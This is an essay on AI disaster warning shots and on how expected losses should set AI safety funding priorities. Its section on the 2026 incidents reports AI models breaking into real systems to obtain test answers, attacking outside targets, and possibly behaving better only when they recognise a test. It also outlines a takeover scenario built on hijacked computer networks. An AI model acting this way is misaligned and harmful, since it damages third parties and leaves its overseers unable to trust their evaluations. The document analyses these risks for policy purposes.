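Disasters have often changed policy, but the size of the change has had little to do with the size of the loss.

| Disaster | Harm | What changed | Where the response fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Negligible radiation and no immediate deaths | Better operator training and emergency planning, and an industry body that inspects American plants | No international agreement |
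| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout across Europe, and more than 300,000 people moved | Two treaties within five months, on warning other countries and sending help | The treaties set no safety standards for reactors |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Nearly 3,000 deaths | Airport security, federal terrorism insurance and two wars | One war was against a largely unrelated government |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | 15 to 35 million extra deaths | Revised health regulations in 2024 and a pandemic treaty in 2025 | The treaty has no enforcement powers and the United States isn't part of it |

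The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody at the time, but about 140,000 people left their homes, utilities cancelled many planned reactors, and regulators approved no new ones until 2012. It is less clear whether that was good policy. The surviving plants became safer, but where coal replaced the cancelled reactors, the smoke probably killed more people than the accident did. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, worries about a similar overreaction to AI. Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* quotes his comparison with the Hindenburg, the airship whose fire in 1937 ended public interest in airships.

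Chernobyl led to treaties quickly because the cause was beyond dispute, the fallout crossed borders, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and diplomatic standing to draft them. After Chernobyl, the world's nuclear operators also formed an association modeled on the American inspection body set up after Three Mile Island, so the earlier, smaller accident had prepared part of the response. The Fukushima accident of 2011 got the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but produced only a non-binding plan.

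The American response to 9/11 was enormous, but part of it was directed at Iraq, which had not carried out the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some American officials already wanted to topple Iraq's government, and the attacks gave them the opportunity. They think politicians could likewise use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, if enough of them were ready beforehand.

COVID-19 cost far more than a trillion dollars, so it is the most relevant of the four cases. It is also the least encouraging. Researchers still dispute whether it began with a laboratory accident. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that it did should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, which make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. In August 2025 that research was continuing largely unrestricted around the world, though the US government seemed inclined to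 stop funding it. Four cases are too few to estimate how often a disaster leads to effective prevention, but COVID-19 shows that a trillion-dollar loss doesn't guarantee it.

### Would people blame AI?

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post written after the July 2026 incidents, lists conditions a disaster must meet to prompt action. It must happen early enough, come as a sudden shock and surprise people. People must also attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development, and someone must have a suitable policy ready.

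Pandemics and cyberattacks, the most plausible candidates for the first trillion-dollar loss, are unlikely to meet some of these conditions. A pathogen may carry no trace of an AI system's help. The company whose model helped might not have kept the conversation, and would have reasons to conceal it. Even if everyone agreed on the cause, governments might respond by developing AI faster, to design vaccines or find software flaws. If a hostile state had attacked a power grid, people would direct most of their anger at that state.

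The post's standard for success is questionable because its aim is to halt the development of more capable AI. A government that built better defences against pandemics after an AI-assisted plague would have learned something useful, even if it did nothing about superintelligence. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* has a similarly high standard: it calls a warning convincing only if more than half of policymakers then want to stop AI development. It adds, more persuasively, that a useful warning must come before the point of no return, which people might pass without noticing.

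Learning from a failure also requires understanding it. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies can't trace failures this way because nobody can inspect a model's reasons as an engineer inspects a wire. Instead, the companies retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. This criticism is fair for repairs to the model itself, but a company can still find and fix a badly isolated test environment.

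### The incidents of 2026

The world got a small warning about misalignment in July 2026, when the two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own testing. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. A misaligned system may therefore go unnoticed for weeks even if it isn't especially good at hiding.

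Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases, reported on 30 July, in which Claude models entered real computer systems during tests. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases and agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to investigate. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered companies' systems during tests.

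The incident at the UK's AI Security Institute was different because the testers had deliberately given the model, Claude Mythos 5, access to the internet. During the July test, it took unauthorised actions that affected people outside the test, though the institute found no resulting harm. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real, unrelated person. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, or they may only have become better at recognising tests, in which case future tests will give fewer warnings even though the danger is the same.

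So far these incidents fit the hopeful view better. The models were capable enough to break into real systems and reckless enough to get caught, and the damage was tiny. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives a more worrying interpretation. Its author, Anthropic head Dario Amodei, fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents as misaligned as those in July, but more capable, could take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote this in September 2026, so the period begins in March 2027. He gives no published calculation for the figure, but a disaster of the kind he describes could cost close to a trillion dollars and still be survivable.

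### How people responded

Policy had begun to change before July without any disaster. The abilities of Claude Mythos Preview alarmed American security officials and financial regulators in April. In early June, President Trump ordered a process for evaluating the hacking abilities of new models (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*). Companies could voluntarily give the government access 30 days before release, but the order expressly ruled out its use to create a mandatory licence. In practice, the government went further, forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models for about two weeks and asking OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol.

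The July breach led to stronger demands. A week after OpenAI disclosed it, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They didn't yet ask any company to slow down. Nolan's sources explain that no company can credibly slow down alone, so the signatories want a neutral way to verify that all of them are slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting, although all would do better by cooperating. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". But in the same week as the letter, Altman was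 in Washington to push for a speedy rollout of OpenAI's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

A small warning helped persuade Amodei to call for slower AI progress. He had once said that much stronger action would depend on better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". In September he called for a slowdown, both because of the Hugging Face breach and because AI had begun to speed up AI development. He proposed first putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments.

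By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei also outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would limit how fast AI can be used to build stronger AI. He still opposes a general pause. Representative Greg Casar, who had called for mandatory safety testing the day after OpenAI's disclosure, introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders in September to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law.

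Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the industry shouldn't set its own pace, especially at the suggestion of a company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf disputes who should decide, but agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. The main federal result so far is the voluntary White House Accord.

All this happened without a trillion-dollar loss, or even a billion-dollar one, so governments and companies do sometimes act before a catastrophe. There is less evidence that they have done enough. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed the signs that its staff missed, but a voluntary arrangement at one company doesn't restrain the others, and nobody has shown that it would stop the more capable group of agents that Amodei describes.

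### Work before and after

Anyone who expects a survivable warning has good reason to prepare for it now. *Preparing for a warning shot* recommends deciding how to respond in advance, before panic and commercial interests influence the decision. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes three phases. First, AI companies would define which events count as incidents and make a safety case before releasing a model. They would then report incidents promptly to a government agency, which would contain them. Afterwards, the agency would use its access to the AI system to strengthen defences against future incidents. Good records would also make it easier to establish whether AI caused a disaster. The similar question of whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory is still unresolved.

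If no large warning is coming, the most important work has to happen before the first catastrophe. Researchers would have to find out whether models hide their aims, and governments would have to limit dangerous development based on small incidents and laboratory results. *Warning shots*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that politicians may accept such limits once they realise that a single AI incident could kill them too. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one, but they feared that a wartime enemy might build the bomb first, and that fear made them build it faster.

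People who want to wait for evidence should at least support collecting it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. It proposes 15 goals for policies that would help governments identify and study AI risks. Such policies are useful whether or not one favors waiting, because they help governments notice small warnings and interpret large ones.

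The most valuable work after a first catastrophe would depend on what caused it. If criminals had misused a weak model, the public would probably demand defences against criminals, which might do nothing about a misaligned system. Researchers who understood the difference would have perhaps a few months to explain it before governments settled on a response. They would be far more likely to succeed if they had already drafted the laws and earned officials' trust, as the nuclear agency had before Chernobyl.

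## How the size of damage should set research priorities

A simple rule for a funder with a limited budget is to fund the research that most reduces the expected loss from AI catastrophes per dollar. By this rule, the largest possible disaster isn't always the best one to work on.

### Three imaginary programmes

Suppose a funder has to choose between three research programmes. The $543.5 trillion figure for the cost of human extinction comes from Stix and colleagues, and the other inputs are invented.

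| Programme | Damage if the disaster happens | Change in its yearly chance | Fall in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud prevention | $10 billion | From 20% to 15% | $0.5 billion a year |
| Cyber defence | $1 trillion | From 1% to 0.9% | $1 billion a year |
| Alignment research | $543.5 trillion | Down by 0.001 percentage points | $5.4 billion a year |

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, ranks first even though it changes the probability of disaster least. But the ranking is sensitive to the estimates. Fraud prevention ties with cyber defence if it cuts the chance of a fraud disaster to 10% instead of 15%. Alignment research falls behind cyber defence if it lowers the risk of extinction by less than 0.00018 percentage points, and nobody could distinguish a reduction that small from one five times as large.

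The dollar value assigned to extinction also affects the ranking. If each life is valued at $14.2 million, extinction would be a loss of $114,000 trillion, and alignment research would come first even if it were a thousand times less effective than the table assumes.

The table also leaves out what the programmes cost. If fraud prevention costs $20 million a year, cyber defence $100 million and alignment research $1 billion, then fraud prevention saves $25 per dollar spent, cyber defence $10 and alignment research $5.40, which reverses the order.

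Research can reduce the damage from a catastrophe as well as its probability. If the trillion-dollar attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, better backups that halved the loss would save an average of $5 billion a year, five times as much as the cyber defence programme would.

### Tractability and neglectedness

Grantmakers find it hard to predict how much a programme will lower the probability of a catastrophe, so they often ask how tractable and how neglected the problem is. A problem is tractable if extra work removes a good share of the risk. It is neglected if it gets little money, which matters because funders usually pick the most promising projects first, so a neglected problem probably has more of them left to fund.

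Suppose two problems each have an expected loss of $10 billion a year. Research on one gets $50 million a year, and research on the other gets $1 billion. For both, 10% more funding lowers the risk by 1%. An extra $10 million is a 20% increase for the neglected problem, so it lowers that risk by 2% and saves $200 million a year. For the better-funded problem, it is a 1% increase, which lowers the risk by 0.1% and saves $10 million a year.

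Neglect can also be a bad sign. A problem may get little money because nobody knows how to make progress on it. Who else would pay for the work matters too. A company whose AI agents lose customers' money has good reason to make them reliable, but it can't charge anyone for a slightly smaller chance of extinction. An extra dollar from a charity or government therefore probably does less for reliability than the expected losses alone suggest.

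### How much is extinction risk worth reducing?

The economist Charles Jones has tried to calculate how much a country should spend on the largest of these risks. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a typical American who divides income between consumption and safety. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either kills everybody or doesn't. The person chooses the safety spending, x, that makes this sum as large as possible:

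u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the benefit of consuming c now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, V is the value of life afterwards, and β discounts that value because it comes later. More safety spending lowers both consumption and the chance of extinction. The best choice satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income that goes to safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the discounted value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. At $10 million a life and $56,000 of consumption a year, v is about 180. With a 1% risk and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so the person should spend nearly 2% of income on safety. This gives no weight to future generations.

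For the main result, Jones assumes that spending could remove half of the 1% risk at most, and that a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. After spending n years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk is

δ = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5ⁿ

Jones assumes that spending one year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and that no amount of spending could lower it below 0.5%. Under these assumptions, he finds it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%.

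| Change in the assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he recommended spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

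These results seem to contain a mistake. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. It would cut the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, so the cost is about four times the benefit. The mistake appears to come from the equation, which includes only one year of lost consumption although the spending lasts ten. If it included all ten, the best amount to spend under the main assumptions would be zero, and the quick estimate of 1.8% would fall to about 0.2%.

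The case for spending much more than today still holds. Even 0.2% of American GDP is about $62 billion a year, and in slides from August 2025, Jones said it was easy to justify $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP. That comes to $1 trillion over ten years. The American lives saved would be enough to justify this spending if it lowered the risk from 1% to 0.97%. On Jones's curve it would lower the risk only to 0.989%, so it would have to reduce the risk by nearly three times as much as he assumes. That is plausible, because on his curve the first billion dollars does only 25% more good than the ten-thousandth billion. In most research, the difference between early and later spending is much larger.

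In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised the paper's boldness but questioned its inputs. He pointed out that the expert surveys behind the risk estimates may suffer from overconfidence and the framing of their questions. Safety spending is also hard to separate from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposed safety measures affect both. For comparison, he put American spending on climate change, a threat with more predictable probabilities, at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

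### When the worst cases swamp the sum

Expected loss can fail as a guide when nobody knows how bad a disaster could get. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows this for climate change. The paper starts from the fact that experience tells us little about the probabilities of events far outside it. We can't rule out extreme outcomes, and the probability we have to give them shrinks only slowly as they get worse. An extra dollar is also worth more to people the poorer they are. On one common assumption, it is worth 100 times as much to somebody after they lose 90% of their consumption.

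| Consumption left after the disaster | Chance (invented) | Value of an extra dollar, compared with today | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| A hundredth | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| A thousandth | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Each row adds ten times as much as the one before, so the total has no limit. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should give up almost everything they have to leave slightly more for those who would live through the worst cases. It is known as the dismal theorem.

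Weitzman's solution is to cap the worst-case loss, using a figure like the value of a statistical life but for civilisation as a whole. The answer depends heavily on that figure. Estimates of the price of extinction range from $400 trillion to $336,000 trillion, so the alignment programme in the first table could be worth from $4 billion to $3.4 trillion a year.

Nordhaus (2010) stresses that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. If the chance in the table fell a thousandfold from row to row instead of tenfold, the whole sum would be about 1.1. People's behaviour also counts against the theorem, because they accept a small chance of death when they drive to work, which they wouldn't do if avoiding ruin were worth any sacrifice.

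Weitzman answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics (Weitzman 2011). For AI, the basic idea is that a loss estimate with an upper limit chosen for convenience may leave out most of the expected loss. But the theorem can't be used to set priorities, because if the expected losses from misaligned AI and from engineered pandemics are both infinite, a funder has no way to choose between them.

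A related objection is that research priorities end up depending on tiny probabilities. Anybody can claim that a project lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, which would make the project worth $5.4 billion if extinction is counted as a $543.5 trillion loss. If the true reduction is one in ten million, the project is worth $54 million, and no experiment could show which estimate is right.

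This objection is much weaker when the risk itself isn't tiny. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. A programme that lowers a 5% risk by 0.001 percentage points removes one part in 5,000 of it, which is about as small as the share of traffic deaths that a single road-safety project prevents. Whatever the size of the risk, it is sensible to ask for evidence of an intermediate result, such as a method that reliably detects hidden aims in models, before multiplying a project's estimated risk reduction by trillions of dollars.

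### Why catastrophes can't be ranked one at a time

Even good estimates for each catastrophe wouldn't be enough to decide which ones to prevent. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that it can be a mistake to prevent every catastrophe whose prevention, considered alone, is worth its cost.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen later unless people prevent them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. People would pay up to 40% to prevent one, so both projects look worthwhile. If consumption starts at 1, and welfare is minus (1 ÷ consumption now + 1 ÷ consumption later), the results are:

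| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Preventing only one of the two catastrophes is best, because paying for the first project makes people poorer, so paying the second 35% hurts more. They would pay 60% of consumption to prevent both, not the 80% you get by adding what they would pay to prevent each one alone. Starting with the worst catastrophe and working down the list can also go wrong. In Martin and Pindyck's example with three catastrophes, the first is the best one to prevent alone, but the best choice overall is to prevent only the second and third.

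Martin and Pindyck also try rough numbers for seven real threats: a very deadly virus, a climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. With moderate aversion to risk, society should prevent all of them except earthquakes and the climate catastrophe. With strong aversion, it should prevent the climate catastrophe too, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. They call their inputs for the less familiar threats speculative, and the seven don't include AI.

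This matters less for research grants than for the sums that Jones discusses. When projects are few and small compared with the economy, Martin and Pindyck accept the ordinary rule of funding any project whose benefits exceed its cost. A $100 million grant is too small to make anyone noticeably poorer, but spending 8% of GDP on AI safety would. Advocates for preventing pandemics and nuclear war could use the same reasoning to ask for 8% each.

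The method treats catastrophes as repeated cuts in consumption, and its formulas break down if the tails are too heavy, so it excludes the cases that worried Weitzman. It also doesn't fit extinction well. In the model, the threat of a second catastrophe makes preventing the first more valuable, because people will be poorer and will need the money more. If the second catastrophe is extinction, the threat can instead make preventing the first less valuable, since there may be nobody left to benefit.

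### What three cut-offs favour

Funders and lawmakers often skip these calculations. They set a damage threshold and work on whatever could exceed it, and that threshold largely determines which research gets funded.

| Cut-off | Research it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, as in several American laws | Making AI systems reliable and preventing fraud | Such losses are common enough to show whether the research works |
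| $1 trillion | Cyber defence, biosecurity and resilience | The losses are enormous, but people survive and can recover faster if they prepare |
| Human extinction | Alignment and loss-of-control research | Nobody can repair the damage, so only prevention helps |

A billion-dollar cut-off includes all the larger disasters, but in practice it draws money towards the smaller ones, because progress on them is easier to measure. For example, a bank can tell within a year whether a new tool has reduced fraud, whereas nobody can measure a change in the chance of extinction.

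The share of expected loss that a trillion-dollar cut-off excludes depends on how likely extreme losses are. If losses between $1 billion and $543.5 trillion follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5, events below a trillion dollars account for 97% of the expected loss. With an exponent of 1 they account for 52%, and with 0.7 only 13%. We can't tell from past losses which exponent is right, so it seems wiser for a funder to divide money between events above and below a trillion dollars than to commit to a single cut-off.

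Sorting research by the size of disaster also fails when one method works against several risks. For example, a tool that watches AI agents for suspicious behaviour might lower the fraud risk in the first table from 20% to 19%, the cyber risk from 1% to 0.95%, and the risk of extinction by 0.0001 percentage points. Those changes are worth $0.1 billion, $0.5 billion and $0.54 billion a year. For each risk, the specialised programme does better, but the tool's total value of $1.14 billion a year is higher than the cyber defence programme's. A funder who counted only extinction would miss more than half of the tool's value.

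Many real methods overlap like this. Security that stops criminals from stealing a model also makes it harder for the model to copy itself to other computers. DNA suppliers that check their customers can obstruct both a terrorist and an AI system that tries to order a virus. Martin and Pindyck treat all the catastrophes that one policy prevents as a single catastrophe, and adding the tool's three benefits together does much the same. Some overlaps are harmful, though. Research that makes AI agents reliable enough for a power company to trust them with its grid reduces small losses but makes a very large one possible.

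### The case for funding more than loss of control

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, held a contest for essays that might change its views on AI. One entry, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, argued that the foundation should not focus mainly on AI systems escaping human control. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

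The essay estimates the chance of each kind of catastrophe if somebody builds AGI by 2070:

| | Loss of control | Other AI catastrophes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity never recovers | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Humanity recovers | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

The 26% comes from forecasts on Metaculus, where forecasters gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within five years at some point before 2100 and, if that happened, a 46% chance that AI would be the cause. The product is 17%, and dividing it by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 26%. To split this total, the essay sorts possible futures by how intensely developers compete, how fast AI improves, whether one AI system or several come to dominate, and whether the systems are aligned. For each combination, it gives a guess of how likely a catastrophe is to involve loss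 of control and how likely humanity is to recover.

By these figures, the two kinds of permanent catastrophe are about equally likely. The essay recommends that the foundation also work on nuclear war and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely. For example, the foundation could push governments to drop plans to launch nuclear weapons as soon as they detect an incoming attack, since waiting a few more minutes might reveal a false alarm.

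The near-equality depends mostly on the guess that humanity would never recover from over a third of the catastrophes that don't involve loss of control. If that share were only a tenth, the 6.0% would fall to 1.7%, and loss of control would be more than three times as likely to cause permanent ruin. The essay states that it uses single best guesses instead of ranges. It also doesn't estimate how much a dollar would reduce either risk, so equal probabilities wouldn't justify equal funding. The lower half of the table supports the recommendation more strongly, because about three quarters of the catastrophes from which humanity recovers don't involve loss of control. A funder who cares about trillion-dollar losses as well as extinction has good reason to work on both kinds of catastrophe.

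### What dollars leave out

Converting every harm into money makes some harms, such as deaths in poor countries, look small. A government that used AI to end free elections might not lower GDP. Lashkari raises a similar problem for Jones's model, which counts death as the only harm. Mass unemployment or the concentration of power in a few hands could be disastrous without killing anyone.

Funders have to compare these harms somehow, and those who refuse to put a price on them still do so implicitly. But they don't have to combine the harms into a single total. They can list deaths, lost output and lost political freedom separately, and check whether a programme still ranks above others when the weights change. Work on model theft probably would, because thieves could use stolen models for fraud, weapons or repression. When the ranking depends on the weights, the choice is a moral one, and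 elected governments have a better claim to make it than foundations do.

If AI systems' mistakes cause gradual harm that costs $50 billion every year, the expected loss is the same as from a trillion-dollar disaster with a 5% chance of happening each year. A funder who uses a cut-off of a trillion dollars per event will ignore the gradual harm, even though the expected losses are equal. Funders who compare expected losses instead may well start with the gradual harm, since it is easier to study something that happens every day.

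### The case for resilience

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) is the most direct recent challenge to current priorities. It argues for a broad portfolio of defences, with alignment as only one part. It describes resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected part and argues that it should become central.

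Their main reason is that they expect highly capable models to stay widely available. If so, neither aligning careful companies' models nor trying to keep dangerous models from malicious users will stop people from misusing other models. They also think the speed of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's abilities, which leaves time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor had developed the underlying view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they reject the idea of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

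The preparation seems to be going slowly in infrastructure. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, warns that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks.

Resilience has a large advantage under the expected-loss rule because it reduces damage whatever the cause. Suppose the yearly chance of a $2 trillion disaster is 0.3% from cyberattacks, 0.2% from pandemics and 0.1% from loss of control. Resilience measures that halved the damage from all three would cut expected losses by $6 billion a year. Alignment research that halved only the chance of loss of control would cut them by $1 billion a year.

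The comparison reverses if loss of control can end in extinction. If one such event in ten killed everyone, the expected loss from extinction would be $54 billion a year, and halving the chance of loss of control would save about $27 billion of that. Backups and vaccine factories would save little if an AI system was working against the people who use them. So the disagreement is mostly about how likely AI is to become that powerful and that hostile. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, but report that AI agents couldn't do open-ended research that expert reviewers would accept in their first tests. People who expect faster progress have a good reason to put alignment first, though they would still need resilience against everything short of extinction.

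### Where the money goes now

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the biggest funder of AI safety, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. No complete count of the field's spending seems to exist, but several funders publish figures.

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million | Technical AI safety, security and building up the field |
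| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $34 million | 86% AI, 7% biosecurity |
| Alignment Project, since July 2025 | £27 million | Alignment research |
| OpenAI Foundation, commitment | $25 billion | "Societal resilience in the age of AI" |

The first figure comes from Manifund and the second from *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which categorised 89 organisations using their website descriptions. The AI Security Institute reports that the Alignment Project, an international fund, has chosen its first 60 grants and that £5.6 million of its funding comes from OpenAI.

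The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about 12 times as much to AI as to biosecurity. That would be hard to justify for a funder concerned with trillion-dollar losses, since causing a pandemic is one of the most likely ways for AI to do that much damage. The split makes more sense for a funder concerned with extinction. Governments also already spend far more on public health than on alignment, which is another reason for a funder to favor AI.

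*AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) describes the OpenAI Foundation's commitment, which is about 70 times what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. If the foundation spends most of it on resilience, the claim that resilience is the most neglected defence will soon be out of date. But committing money isn't the same as spending it, and resilience is only one of the three priorities on the foundation's website, alongside programmes such as curing diseases.

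Grants are also an incomplete measure of effort. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. A likely reason is that AI companies do much of that research themselves. A funder who judged how neglected a field is by grants alone would badly overestimate how much interpretability needs the money.

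Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimates that funding could rise to $40 billion a year, depending on two companies' share listings. Anthropic has since listed its shares. At that scale, the field would probably lack researchers and good projects rather than money, and a funder could afford to work on fraud, pandemics and alignment at once.

But money that depends on AI shares may disappear when it is most useful. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent cited an estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the large donors, like the AI company employees who might become donors, are heavily invested in AI. Another respondent thought losing their money might not matter, since safety funding would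 be worth much less after a crash. That is reasonable if AI has merely disappointed investors, but not if an AI disaster caused the crash. Researchers would then have a few months to influence governments, just when their donors had lost most of their wealth. A funder who wants to be useful after a first catastrophe should therefore keep some money out of AI shares.
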